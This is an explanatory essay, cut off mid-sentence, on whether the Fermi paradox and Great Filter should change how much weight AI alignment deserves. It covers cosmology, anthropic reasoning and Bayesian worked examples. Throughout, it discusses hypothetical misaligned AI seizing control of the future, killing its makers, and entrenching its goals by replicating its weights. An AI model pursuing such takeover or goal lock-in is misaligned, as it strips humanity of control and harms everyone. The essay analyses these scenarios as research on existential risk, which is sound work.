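# How the Fermi paradox bears on the stakes of AI alignment

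## Background: what AI alignment could decide, and what the empty sky tells us

The Fermi paradox is that nobody has found signs of other technological civilizations, even though one might expect to see them all over the sky. The universe holds a vast number of stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, and a technological civilization could spread across its galaxy in a small fraction of that time.

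AI alignment is the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue goals that their makers would endorse. Misaligned AI means AI that takes control of the future and pursues goals its makers would reject. (People often use the word for milder failures too, but only this kind matters on a cosmic scale.)

Many people who think alignment matters enormously reason from how much of the universe a civilization from Earth could one day use. The Fermi paradox bears on this argument because its estimates would have to change if other civilizations will take most of that space, or if something stops every civilization at about our stage.

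### Why advanced AI could settle the matter

The argument assumes that advanced AI will make expansion through space feasible, and that whatever goals guide the expansion when it begins will keep guiding it.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and on to other galaxies. Each craft would carry an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can, along with tiny robots to build an industrial base and radio telescopes for receiving further instructions. Forethought thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI drives very rapid technological progress. Supplying the launch energy may be easier than completing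 the journey. Ord (2021) points out in *The Edges of Our Universe* that craft would have to survive for millions of years between galaxies, withstand collisions with dust, and then brake at the far end. Ord also thinks biological humans would find such journeys particularly difficult. If so, machines will do most of the travelling, and their goals will matter a great deal.

Past regimes were temporary because rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that reliably served their aims afterwards. Forethought describes how AGI might remove each of these limits, allowing a regime's goals to last. A dominant power could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and put the police and army under its control. It could then store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) in many places, and periodically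 reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. Digital minds do not age, and their designers can choose their preferences. If star systems are also much easier to defend than to seize, whoever settles them first can keep them. These methods do not depend on the goal being good, so a misaligned AI could use them to preserve its own goals.

An obvious objection is that nothing in history has stayed fixed for long. Forethought answers by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past change need not continue, but it gives no reason to think change will stop this century. For that, Forethought relies on forecasts that AGI is probably a few decades away at most. It estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction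 or AI takeover.

Ord argues that the values of a civilization that lasts for billions of years may drift until something very different has taken its place, and that cosmic expansion will eventually cut its outposts off from one another. If aligned and misaligned AI eventually led to the same outcome, alignment would decide only the early part of the future. The long-term importance of alignment therefore depends heavily on the premise that goals last, and the evidence for that premise is an argument about technologies that do not yet exist.

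### Three futures, and what alignment is worth

Grant both premises for now. The long-run possibilities then fall into three groups:

- aligned AI expands from Earth;
- misaligned AI expands from Earth;
- nothing expands from Earth.

These categories depend on whether something spreads outward from Earth and what it is trying to achieve, not on whether humans survive. Forethought expects that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization, which would count as misaligned expansion. But an AI might kill everyone and then stop, because it breaks down or because its goals require nothing beyond Earth. That outcome belongs under "nothing expands from Earth", along with a pandemic that leaves no survivors and a humanity that lives on comfortably but never leaves the solar system. Even if nothing expands from Earth, the region around us might not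 stay empty, since another civilization might come.

The stakes of alignment are the difference in expected value between a future shaped by aligned AI and one shaped by misaligned AI. (Expected value is the average over the ways things could turn out, weighted by their probability.) In symbols:

stakes = V × (a − m)

Here V is the volume of space that AI from Earth ends up controlling, a is the value per unit of volume if the AI is aligned, and m is the value per unit of volume if it is misaligned. For illustration, if a is 1 and m is 0.1, the stakes are 0.9V. If the misaligned future contained so much suffering that m were −0.5, the stakes would be 1.5V.

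The formula is simplified in three ways. It uses the same volume for both kinds of AI; if they would claim different volumes, one has to compare a times the first volume with m times the second. It also treats value as proportional to volume, so that the billionth galaxy full of good lives counts for as much as the first. Someone who thinks value levels off will care less about V. Finally, it leaves out what other civilizations do with the rest of space, which doesn't affect the comparison as long as they would do the same thing whichever AI came from Earth.

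To get the value of a particular piece of alignment work, multiply the stakes by the change it makes to the chance of getting aligned rather than misaligned AI, which is usually small.

### How much is within reach

Physics, as well as aliens, can affect V. The expansion of space is speeding up, so distant galaxies recede ever faster, and a probe sent towards one beyond a certain distance will never arrive. Ord calculates that the limit for a light signal leaving Earth today is 16.5 billion light years. This is a comoving distance, which means how far away a place is now, ignoring later expansion. The sphere inside that limit is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe.

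The reachable universe is much smaller than the observable universe, the region from which light or another signal has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. The reachable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. Volume scales with the cube of the radius, so the reachable share is (16.5 / 46.4)³, or about 4.5%. The model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* uses the same figure. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

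The cosmic endowment is the part of the matter and energy in this region that a civilization from Earth could use. The size of that part is very uncertain. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be hopeless to collect.

The reachable universe also shrinks. Light starting from the Big Bang can travel at most 62.9 billion light years, and the observable and reachable radii always add up to that total. Each year the observable radius grows by about one light year, and the reachable radius shrinks by the same amount. This puts around three more galaxies out of reach each year, or about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years loses about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only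 the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be reachable.

Traveling slowly reduces the volume a civilization can reach much more than leaving late does. A craft that averages a fraction f of the speed of light gets f times as far as light would, so it can reach only f³ of the volume. That is about half at 80% of light speed and a thousandth at 10%. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a civilization might never leave the Milky Way.

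All of these distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Recent observations cast some doubt on that assumption. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and a constant density corresponds to w = −1. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that maps galaxies to trace how space has expanded, favor a w that has changed from below −1 in the past to above −1 today, according to the *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026). *Beyond $j=1$* (2026) puts the evidence against the standard constant-density model at roughly three to four standard deviations, which is suggestive but short of the five that physicists usually require. It also warns that the results behind this figure are not independent of one another.

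Ord considers fixed values of w other than −1. Between −1 and −1/3, only a finite number of galaxies would ever be reachable, much as now. Above −1/3 there would be no such limit, and a civilization could keep spreading until it met others on every side. Below −1, the expansion of the universe would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. A modest departure from the standard model would thus change the 4.5% figure but leave a limit in place. A w that keeps changing could in principle end up in any of these ranges.

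### The Fermi observation and the Great Filter

The Fermi observation is that we see no alien civilization here or in the sky. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes it as the absence of any trace, direct or indirect, of extraterrestrial intelligence.

The absence of visible alien civilizations tells us something only if we would have noticed them. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argues that we would have. Life on Earth has spread into nearly every niche open to it, and a few adventurous members of a species are enough to start colonizing a new one. Colonists who arrived in large numbers would change what they found, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors or taking the stars apart. Yet astronomers have been very successful at explaining planets, stars and whole galaxies as dead matter following simple physical processes.

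Hanson therefore concludes that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has given rise to a civilization that expanded in this way and reached us. Some combination of unlikely steps, called the Great Filter, must keep almost all matter from getting that far. Hanson's list of stages starts with a suitable star system, followed by self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, and tool-using animals with big brains. The last two stages are humanity's present position and an explosion of colonization.

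The filter has to be severe overall, but no single step has to be nearly impossible. Hanson suggests about nine hard biological steps, plus getting the right planet and not destroying ourselves soon. If one candidate in a hundred passed each of these eleven steps, only one in 10²² would pass them all, compared with a billion trillion (10²¹) stars. One extremely unlikely step and ten easy ones could produce the same overall odds.

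We also can't tell from the total where the hardest steps are. If the filter is early, they came before humanity's present stage, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, and we have already been lucky. If the filter is late, they are still ahead of us, and most civilizations that reach our stage never expand.

### Three readings of the silence

The simplest reading of the empty sky is that we are alone. This has to be a claim about some region, since an infinite and roughly uniform universe would contain infinitely many civilizations (Bostrom 2024, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*). The region that matters for V is the one from which another civilization could compete with us. According to Ord's geometry, rivals that set out at about the same time as us would have to be within 33 billion light years, twice the reachable radius, for their reach to overlap ours. Civilizations that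 started earlier could come from further away.

Other civilizations may be expanding where we can't yet see them. We see distant places as they were long ago, and a fast-expanding civilization would arrive soon after the first light that showed it was coming. In Ord's example, aliens spread at half the speed of light, so they have covered half the distance to Earth by the time the first sign of them reaches us. The closer their speed is to that of light, the less warning we would get. They could also hide on purpose by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer get ahead of their frontier.

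In one simulated universe from the Center on Long-Term Risk, civilizations are common, but space looks empty from most places. About 7,000 expanding civilizations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they spread at 80% of light speed. They already control around 22% of space, but their light has reached only about 35% of it, so an observer in the remaining 65% sees no one. For Earth, the median wait before one becomes visible is 1.5 billion years. This simulated universe was the best fit among a million random draws from the model. It shows that a universe can coherently be both crowded and empty-looking, but how likely this is depends on estimates of how many civilizations expand.

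The remaining possibility is that other civilizations exist, advanced and perhaps very old, but don't visibly expand or alter their surroundings. They might prefer to stay at home, or leave most of the cosmos untouched as a kind of nature reserve. Hanson finds this hard to believe as a full explanation, because nearly every civilization would have to show restraint. A single civilization that expanded, or one faction within it, could fill the sky with signs of itself. He allows that such restraint is logically possible, and that large-scale engineering might be impossible or look natural from afar.

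Either an early or a late filter could explain why we are alone, if we are. An early filter would leave us alone if it is strict enough, and a late filter could do so if civilizations tend to destroy themselves. If they survive and stall instead, a late filter could leave us among quiet neighbours.

### What our own existence tells us

Besides seeing an empty sky, we also know that a civilization arose here, and writers disagree about what follows from that. Some see life on Earth as a sign that life arises easily. Others point out that however rare life is, everyone who asks the question will find that it arose on their own planet. Anthropics is the field that studies such problems, and two of its rules recur throughout the debate.

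Imagine a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates 10 people and on tails 1,000, each in an identical sealed room. One of them wakes up, knowing all this, and wonders how the coin landed.

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) defines the self-sampling assumption (SSA) as the rule that one should reason as if chosen at random from all observers in a suitable reference class. If the class is everyone the machine creates, every member wakes in a room like this one whichever way the coin landed. Waking up there therefore favours neither outcome, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

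*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) gives a version of the self-indication assumption (SIA) in which an observer should reason, other things being equal, as if selected at random from all *possible* observers. SIA therefore weights each possible world by its prior probability times the number of observers in our situation that it contains. Heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 10 = 5 and tails gets 1/2 × 1,000 = 500, so the probability of heads is 5/505, or just under 1%.

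Now suppose the rooms are numbered from 1, and our subject learns that theirs is between 1 and 10. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but if it landed tails, a random member of the class had only a 1 in 100 chance of being in one of those rooms. Under SSA, the probability of heads rises from 50% to about 99%. Under SIA, tails was initially a hundred times as likely as heads, and the new evidence favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads becomes 50%. The two rules therefore give different probabilities both before and after the discovery.

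The same reasoning applies with planets in place of rooms. Given two theories of how often civilizations arise, SIA favours the one with more civilizations in our position, unless that many would have made the sky look different. SSA gives no weight to numbers alone. It favours worlds in which observers like us make up a large share of the reference class, so its results can depend on which class is used: all humans, all intelligent beings, or all minds including artificial ones. There is no consensus on how to choose the class or on which rule is right. Some writers avoid choosing between the rules by using anthropic decision theory (ADT), which leaves the probabilities alone and counts the effects of a decision across all copies of the person making it.

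## Great Filter arguments for and against putting AI risk first

Advanced AI is an obvious candidate for a late filter, since it could arrive soon and might kill everyone. Some writers therefore see the lack of visible alien civilizations as a reason to worry more about AI. Others draw the opposite conclusion, because an AI that overthrew its makers would probably spread through space, where we would notice it.

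### The argument that AI is the filter

The case for worrying more goes like this:

1. We see no other civilizations, so something stops nearly all of them from expanding.
2. Civilizations build advanced AI shortly before they become able to expand.
3. So AI is probably what stops them.
4. So AI should come first among the dangers we try to reduce.

The astrophysicist Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, defends a detailed version of the argument that AI is the Great Filter. Garrett assumes that technological civilizations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and that they all invent AI. Garrett argues that AI advances quickly because the work is mostly computation, while settling other planets is limited by energy, materials and biology. Civilizations therefore face the dangers of AI while they still live on a single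 planet, where one disaster can wipe them out.

Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons well before it becomes superintelligent, and its rapid decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Or a superintelligent AI might decide that keeping its makers alive takes too much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus. A civilization spread over several planets could survive such a disaster on one of them and learn from it, but Garrett expects most civilizations to settle other planets too late.

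On this view a civilization sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. Garrett puts that lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in the galaxy are transmitting at any one time. With optimistic values for everything else, the equation reduces to

N = 0.01 × L

so N comes out at one or two. Radio searches could easily miss so few, because large telescopes look at only a small patch of sky at a time.

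Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, suggests that general intelligence itself could be the filter. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, while horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without ever endangering themselves. If the human pattern is typical, intelligent species may destroy themselves soon after they become technological. Klotz calls this speculative, and thinks even a well-aligned AGI would inherit the problem, perhaps on a faster timescale. The argument supports asking whether to build AGI at all more than it supports working on alignment, and Klotz wants AGI developers to have to show that the risks are manageable.

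The timing premise is plausible, but it isn't specific to AI, because engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons appear in the same few centuries. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) repeats Bostrom's two conditions for a technology to be the Great Filter, which are that virtually all advanced civilizations must discover it and that the discovery must almost always end in disaster. It then proposes biotechnology. In one version of its model, a million people are able to destroy civilization, and each has a one in a billion chance per year of doing so, which makes the total risk one in a thousand per year. At that rate, half of all civilizations would be gone after 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would remain after 56,000 years.

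Those odds are severe enough for a Great Filter only because the wait is so long. *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), a blogger's summary of a lecture by the economist James Miller, mentions 2614 as the earliest date we might start colonizing the galaxy. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, about 55% of civilizations would last that long. If AI is the filter, it too has to stop almost every civilization before it can leave home, so a merely large chance of disaster would not be enough.

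Another problem with AI as a candidate is that a superintelligence that kills its makers is still there afterwards. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of galaxy-wide civilizations as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. But his own figures make this hard to believe if the AIs survive. The equation N = 0.01 × L implies one new civilization per century in the Milky Way, or 50 million in five billion years. If one in a million of them ended with an AI that spread, there would have been about 50 such AIs, any one of which could have settled the whole galaxy.

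Short civilizational lifetimes can explain why radio searches find nothing, but not why neither biological civilizations nor their machines have settled the galaxy. Yet in *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, published in The Conversation, Garrett suggests that AI might stop most life from becoming space-faring. A nuclear war that destroyed both people and machines would have that effect, but it would have to happen to almost every civilization to explain why the galaxy is unsettled.

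### The argument that AI cannot be the filter

Gregory Lewis makes the opposite case in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, where "unfriendly" means roughly what "misaligned" means here:

1. A misaligned AI that took control would expand, so we would either see it or already be dead.
2. We see no such AI, and none has reached us.
3. So misaligned AI is not what stops most civilizations at our stage.
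4. If the filter is late, many civilizations have reached our stage, and something other than misaligned AI stopped them.
5. So the more we believe in a late filter, the more we should fear other dangers.

The idea came from an aside by Hanson, who wrote that the disaster ahead of us can't be an unfriendly super-AI, since such an AI ought to be visible. Lewis points out that, conversely, anyone who is confident that misaligned AI is the main danger should think most of the filter is behind us. Otherwise many civilizations would have reached our stage, and we would see some of their AIs spreading through space.

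In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, Katja Grace identifies two kinds of existential risk that can't be part of the filter. (A light cone is the region that light from an event can reach.) The first kind is a disaster that spreads so far that an earlier case elsewhere would have destroyed us too, such as a breakdown of the vacuum of space. The second kind wipes out people, or much of what people value, but leaves something behind that can still colonize space. Grace's examples include superintelligent AI, uploads (human minds copied into computers) and repressive totalitarian states.

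Knowing that there is a large filter gives no reason to think that dangers that couldn't be late filters are more likely. Grace adds that the self-indication assumption doesn't make them more likely either, although it does raise the probability of dangers that could be late filters. Grace therefore concludes that AI is "less of a concern relative to other existential risks than otherwise estimated".

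That claim depends on SIA, and Grace finds the implications of SSA less clear. It is also about how to revise an estimate, so someone who started out thinking AI was by far the greatest danger could make the revision and still rank it first.

In *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Kenzi Amodei would put more weight on risks that come before AI, including ones nobody has thought of, if the filter is late and is not AI. Bostrom thought that remaining in our present, pre-AI state carried little risk compared with the arrival of AI, which was a reason to dislike rapid progress in computer hardware. If there is such a filter, waiting may be much more dangerous than he assumed. Biotechnology and ecological collapse may not seem deadly enough to stop every civilization, so an unknown danger would have to account for the rest of the filter.

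Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, treats the late filter and unfriendly AI as anti-correlated, meaning that if one threatens us, the other probably doesn't. Miller uses Bayesian models to argue that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make us more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we face a late filter, a 10% chance that we face misaligned AI, and an 80% chance that we face neither. Warning signs of a danger always appear if that danger is real. They appear 10% of the time if neither danger is real, and only 1% of the time if the other one is. If we find signs of a late filter, the chance that we are safe from both drops from 80% to 44%. If we then find signs of misaligned AI as well, the chance rises back to 80%, because two false alarms are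 now the most likely explanation.

The effect depends heavily on the 1% rate of false alarms about one danger when the other is real. If that rate were 10% whether or not the other danger was real, the chance that we are safe would fall from 42% after one set of signs to 29% after both. So anti-correlation alone doesn't guarantee Miller's result, because one danger also has to make false alarms about the other unusually rare.

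### Would we see an AI that had taken over?

The case against AI as the filter depends on misaligned AI being visible, but there are two main ways it might not be.

One is that an AI might destroy its makers and then stop. A participant in the *Superintelligence 27* discussion imagines an AI that uses self-replicating nanotechnology to eat every living thing on Earth and never goes any further. Another example is in the comments on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the version of Lewis's post on the forum LessWrong. Someone tells an AI to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. The AI stimulates their brains to produce constant pleasure, works out how to blow up the Sun, and shuts itself down because its task is complete.

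Other commenters reply that an AI trying to maximize its chance of success would still send out probes in case something went wrong. More matter and energy help with almost any goal, so if an AI leaves the stars alone, its designers probably tried to make it do so. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts Garrett's point that AI is dangerous, but doubts that a civilization that had mastered AI and automated industry would not send out at least some quiet probes. Such probes could help it preserve knowledge, guard against disaster and study rare life elsewhere.

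It is quite possible that one particular AI would stop. Explaining the empty sky this way requires nearly all of them to stop. If n civilizations have lost control to AIs that we would have noticed had they expanded, and each AI had an independent chance q of expanding, the chance that we would see nothing is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q is 1%. With ten such civilizations, we would still see nothing about 90% of the time. With a thousand, we would see nothing only about once in 23,000 times. The formula assumes independence, so a feature common to every advanced AI could still stop them all. Without such a feature, AIs that kill everyone and go no further are a poor explanation for why we see no other civilizations, though it is still reasonable to fear such an AI on Earth.

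The other way for a misaligned AI to escape notice is to expand at nearly the speed of light. A commenter in the LessWrong thread calculates that a craft travelling 100,000 light years across the galaxy at 99.9% of light speed would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its launch. Few observers would live in that interval. Another commenter compares this to the fact that we have never seen a giant asteroid wipe out humanity, which surprises nobody because we wouldn't be here if one had.

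This is a good reply to the claim that we would see such AIs coming, but it doesn't explain why nothing has arrived here. If civilizations were common and their AIs expanded this fast, the AIs would have taken most of the available space early on. Most civilizations that saw an empty sky would then have lived much earlier than we do. A critic in the thread argues that this counts against the fast-expansion story under both SIA and SSA.

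The strength of this evidence depends on how far away the AIs would be. An AI launched at that speed from anywhere in the Milky Way more than about 100,100 years ago would already be here, and there have been billions of years in which to launch one. For our own galaxy, then, Lewis's argument doesn't require that we could see AIs from afar, only that none has arrived. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's simulation of a crowded but empty-looking universe shows that many AIs could be expanding in distant galaxies without our having noticed any.

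### Why silence doesn't single out misaligned AI

Amodei notes that a rogue AI colonizing the universe would be just as visible as its makers would have been, and that either would count as getting through the Great Filter. Aligned AI would probably expand too, so we would also expect to see civilizations that had solved alignment. The empty sky is therefore evidence that few civilizations near us have expanded, but we can't infer from it how often the ones that do expand have aligned AI in charge.

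An early filter also explains the silence without requiring any danger ahead. Lewis allows that a planet may have only a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of getting through an intelligence explosion safely. Nine out of ten civilizations would then fail to control AI, but the sky would look empty anyway because there are hardly any civilizations. We could be in terrible danger from AI and be unable to tell from astronomy.

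Advocates of both arguments tend to pass over this possibility. Garrett assumes that other civilizations arise in the Milky Way, and so rules out an early filter strong enough to leave the galaxy to us. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the lack of visible AI disasters as reassuring, but concludes that either we are unique, and the universe is a poor guide to our future, or technological growth levels off before it can do anything visible across space, and only the second option should reassure anyone.

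The silence of the sky does little by itself to show that the filter is late. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* explains that early filters would also leave the sky empty, and that they were already quite probable before we looked. A strong shift towards a late filter requires an extra assumption such as SIA, which counts our own existence as evidence against a severe early filter.

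### A worked example

*The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* (Miller and Felton, 2017) applies Bayes' rule to the question. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The following numbers are only for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Chance of an empty sky | Probability after looking |
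|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Late filter that stops all expansion | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| No filter | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that misaligned AI expands from Earth with probability 0.3 if the filter is early or if there is no filter. If the filter is late, nothing expands, so the probability is 0. Before we look at the sky, the overall chance of misaligned expansion is

(0.6 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.24

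Afterwards it is

(0.75 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.225

So the chance falls from 24% to 22.5%. Lewis and Grace lead us to expect a fall, but this one is small. Most of the probability was already on an early filter, and the silence makes an early filter even more likely.

Now suppose that aligned AI expands with probability 0.5 in the same two cases. The silence lowers its overall chance of expanding from 40% to 37.5%. Because the chance for misaligned AI falls by the same proportion, the odds of aligned against misaligned AI, given that something expands from Earth, stay at 5 to 3.

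Giving a late filter a much higher starting probability of 0.6, with 0.2 each for an early filter and no filter, would lower the chance of misaligned expansion from 12% to 7.5%. The odds of aligned to misaligned AI would still be 5 to 3.

The Fermi observation could be evidence about alignment only if aligned and misaligned AIs differed in how visible they were. Suppose aligned AIs usually left distant space alone while misaligned ones used everything they could reach. An empty sky would then be a hopeful sign about alignment if there were many civilizations, but it would not be evidence either way if we were the first. Lewis and Grace do not argue that the two kinds of AI differ in this way.

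The example also counts only misaligned AI that expands. An AI that kills its makers and stops would belong under the late filter. If such AI accounts for half of the late-filter probability, the empty sky would raise the total chance of catastrophe from AI, with or without expansion, from 0.24 + 0.10 = 34% to 0.225 + 0.125 = 35%. The total would stay the same if such AI made up 30% of the late-filter probability. Whether the empty sky should make us more or less worried about AI therefore depends on which AI disasters we include, and the effect is small either way.

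### From probability to priority

Both arguments draw conclusions about what deserves priority, but these don't follow from probabilities alone. A danger deserves priority if extra work on it does a lot of expected good, which depends on how much the work can reduce the danger and how much we gain from that reduction. A fairly unlikely danger can therefore come first if it is easier to reduce or if avoiding it is worth more.

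The example makes this concrete. After we look at the sky, the late filter has a probability of 25% and misaligned expansion 22.5%, so the late filter is slightly more likely. Take the whole volume that AI from Earth would control as one unit, worth 1 if the AI is aligned, 0.1 if it is misaligned and 0 if nothing expands. Now imagine that the same effort could either turn a tenth of the chance of misaligned AI into a chance of aligned AI, or remove a tenth of the chance of a late filter:

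- Alignment work gains 0.0225 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.020.
- Work on the late filter gains 0.025 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.013.

Working on alignment gains more, even though it addresses the less likely problem, because getting past the late filter only gives us another chance at a good future. AI might still turn out to be misaligned. But if misaligned AI produced 0.8 of the value of aligned AI instead of 0.1, the gain would be about 0.0045 from working on alignment and 0.0185 from working on the late filter, making the late filter a much better target. The comparison also assumes that equal effort reduces both risks equally, which favors the late filter, since something that has stopped every previous civilization is unlikely to be easy to fix.

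People have drawn very different recommendations from the Fermi paradox. Garrett wants rapid international regulation of AI and faster settlement of other planets, although he thinks effective regulation may be close to impossible. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson responded to Grace's anthropic argument for a late filter by sharply raising his estimate of existential risk and becoming much keener on refuges. A refuge could protect people from a pandemic, but it would be far less use against a superintelligent AI seeking the materials the refuge was made of.

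A participant in the *Superintelligence 27* discussion proposes racing to build self-replicating robots in space. The participant reasons that although we don't know which quiet disaster awaits us, we know it stops civilizations before they spread, so launching the robots first would avoid it. Hanson once reached an uncomfortable conclusion by similar reasoning. He called an AI "unambitious" if its values gave it no reason to use the rest of the universe. If the Great Filter is our main reason to expect disaster, unambitious AI should worry us most, and since ambition looks much easier to design than friendliness, perhaps designers should ensure ambition first.

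That would make sense if the aim were simply to get something from Earth to other stars. But robots or an AI with worthless goals would get past the filter just as well as those with good goals, and would then occupy space that something better might have used.

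## If the main obstacle lies ahead of us: anthropic reasoning and expected impact

The absence of visible alien civilizations fits an early filter about as well as a late one. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that our own existence is evidence for a late one. If the filter is late, any AI from Earth has only a tiny chance of ever controlling much of the universe, so the stakes of alignment seem lower.

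### Grace's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. SIA favours worlds where many planets reach our stage.
2. The empty sky limits how many of those civilizations can have expanded.
3. So most civilizations that reach our stage must fail to expand.

In *Very Bad News*, Hanson describes Grace's diagram of three possible worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another, and before space colonization in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the two early-filter worlds, but all three do in the late-filter world. If the worlds are equally probable at first, SIA gives the late-filter world a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

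With realistic numbers, the shift is far larger. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* quotes Grace on someone who sees a one in a billion chance that half the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects the remaining filter to be at most a factor of ten. Grace says SIA would leave this person fairly confident of the large future filter. Suppose the whole filter lets through one candidate in 10²². If half of it (on a logarithmic scale) is still to come, one candidate in 10¹¹ reaches our stage. If only a factor of ten is still to come, one in 10²¹ does. The late-filter world therefore has 10¹⁰ times as many civilizations like ours, so SIA turns odds of a billion to one against it into ten to one in favour.

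These numbers matter even when we account for everything we know about ourselves. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* objected that they don't, then withdrew the objection. It argued that we know we live on Earth, with its particular history and chemistry, and that no alien elsewhere could have our exact experiences, so any world that contains us contains us once, however many aliens it has. But an early filter makes a world less likely to contain us at all. Suppose life arises on one planet in four if the filter is early, and on all four if it is late. Earth then has a 1/4 chance of having life if the filter is early and is certain to have it if the filter is late, so our existence favours the late filter by four to one, even though we could only have existed here.

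SIA favours worlds with many civilizations like ours, and a late filter is only one possible explanation for why we see none of them. Life everywhere might instead have needed most of cosmic history to start, so that many civilizations are appearing now and none has had time to spread. That timing would be a remarkable coincidence, since many stars are billions of years older than the Sun. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) finds the same tension between SIA and the lack of visible civilizations, but treats it as tacit support for its own model, in which destructive "infections" suppress observers.

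### What SSA implies

SSA can support Grace's conclusion, a much stronger one, or neither, depending on the reference class. Suppose there are two equally probable worlds with three planets each. In the early-filter world, all three planets have animals but only one produces a civilization like ours. In the late-filter world, each of the three produces one. One civilization expands in each world. The people at our stage on one planet count as 1 unit, the animals on one planet as 1,000 units, and the descendants of the expanding civilization as 1,000 units.

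| Rule and reference class | People like us, early-filter world | People like us, late-filter world | Probability that the filter is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, people at our stage | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 50% |
| SSA, people at our stage and descendants | 1 of 1,001 | 3 of 1,003 | 75% |
| SSA, people at our stage and animals | 1 of 3,001 | 3 of 3,003 | 75% |
| SIA | 1 | 3 | 75% |

Even including animals in the class favours a late filter only if the early filter comes after animals evolve. If that filter came at the origin of life, the two failed planets would be lifeless. People like us would then make up the same share of the class in both worlds, 1 in 1,001 with the early filter and 3 in 3,003 with the late one.

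Including descendants in the reference class can make SSA more pessimistic than SIA. If nobody in the late-filter world expands, everyone in the reference class there is at our stage, compared with 1 in 1,001 in the early-filter world. SSA therefore favours the late filter by about a thousand to one, while SIA still favours it by only three to one.

In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum applies this reasoning to civilizations that exist today. A galaxy might have a billion planets worth settling, so a galaxy-wide civilization could have a billion times as many people as ours. Even if only 10% of civilizations were that large, all but about one person in a hundred million would live in one. We don't, so Olum concludes that something must be wrong with the reasoning or with our picture of how civilizations develop. One possible explanation is that fewer than one civilization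 in a billion grows large. Olum finds it hard to imagine a single cause that severe, but nine separate obstacles that each stop 90% of civilizations would be enough. Another possible explanation is that members of advanced civilizations may be so different from us that they don't belong in our reference class.

Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compares three anthropic principles and finds that two of them reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the effect of the third, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), depends on the details. Grace concludes that we should raise our estimates if we are confident that one of the three is right. But someone who uses SSA and counts only people at our stage has no anthropic reason to raise their estimate.

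### How much SIA lowers the chance of expansion

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, work out the size of the shift in a model of expanding civilizations. Civilizations reach our stage at a rate γ, a fraction q of them go on to expand, and those that do so travel at a fraction v of the speed of light. The number of observers who reach our stage at about this time and find the space around them empty is proportional to

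γ × e^(−γqv³s)

The first factor is the rate at which civilizations like ours appear, and the second is the share of space that no civilization has taken yet. The constant s measures how much space and time earlier civilizations have had to reach us, allowing for when habitable planets formed.

Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord spread their prior evenly over a very wide range of them. Applying SIA and averaging over γ then gives a simple rule:

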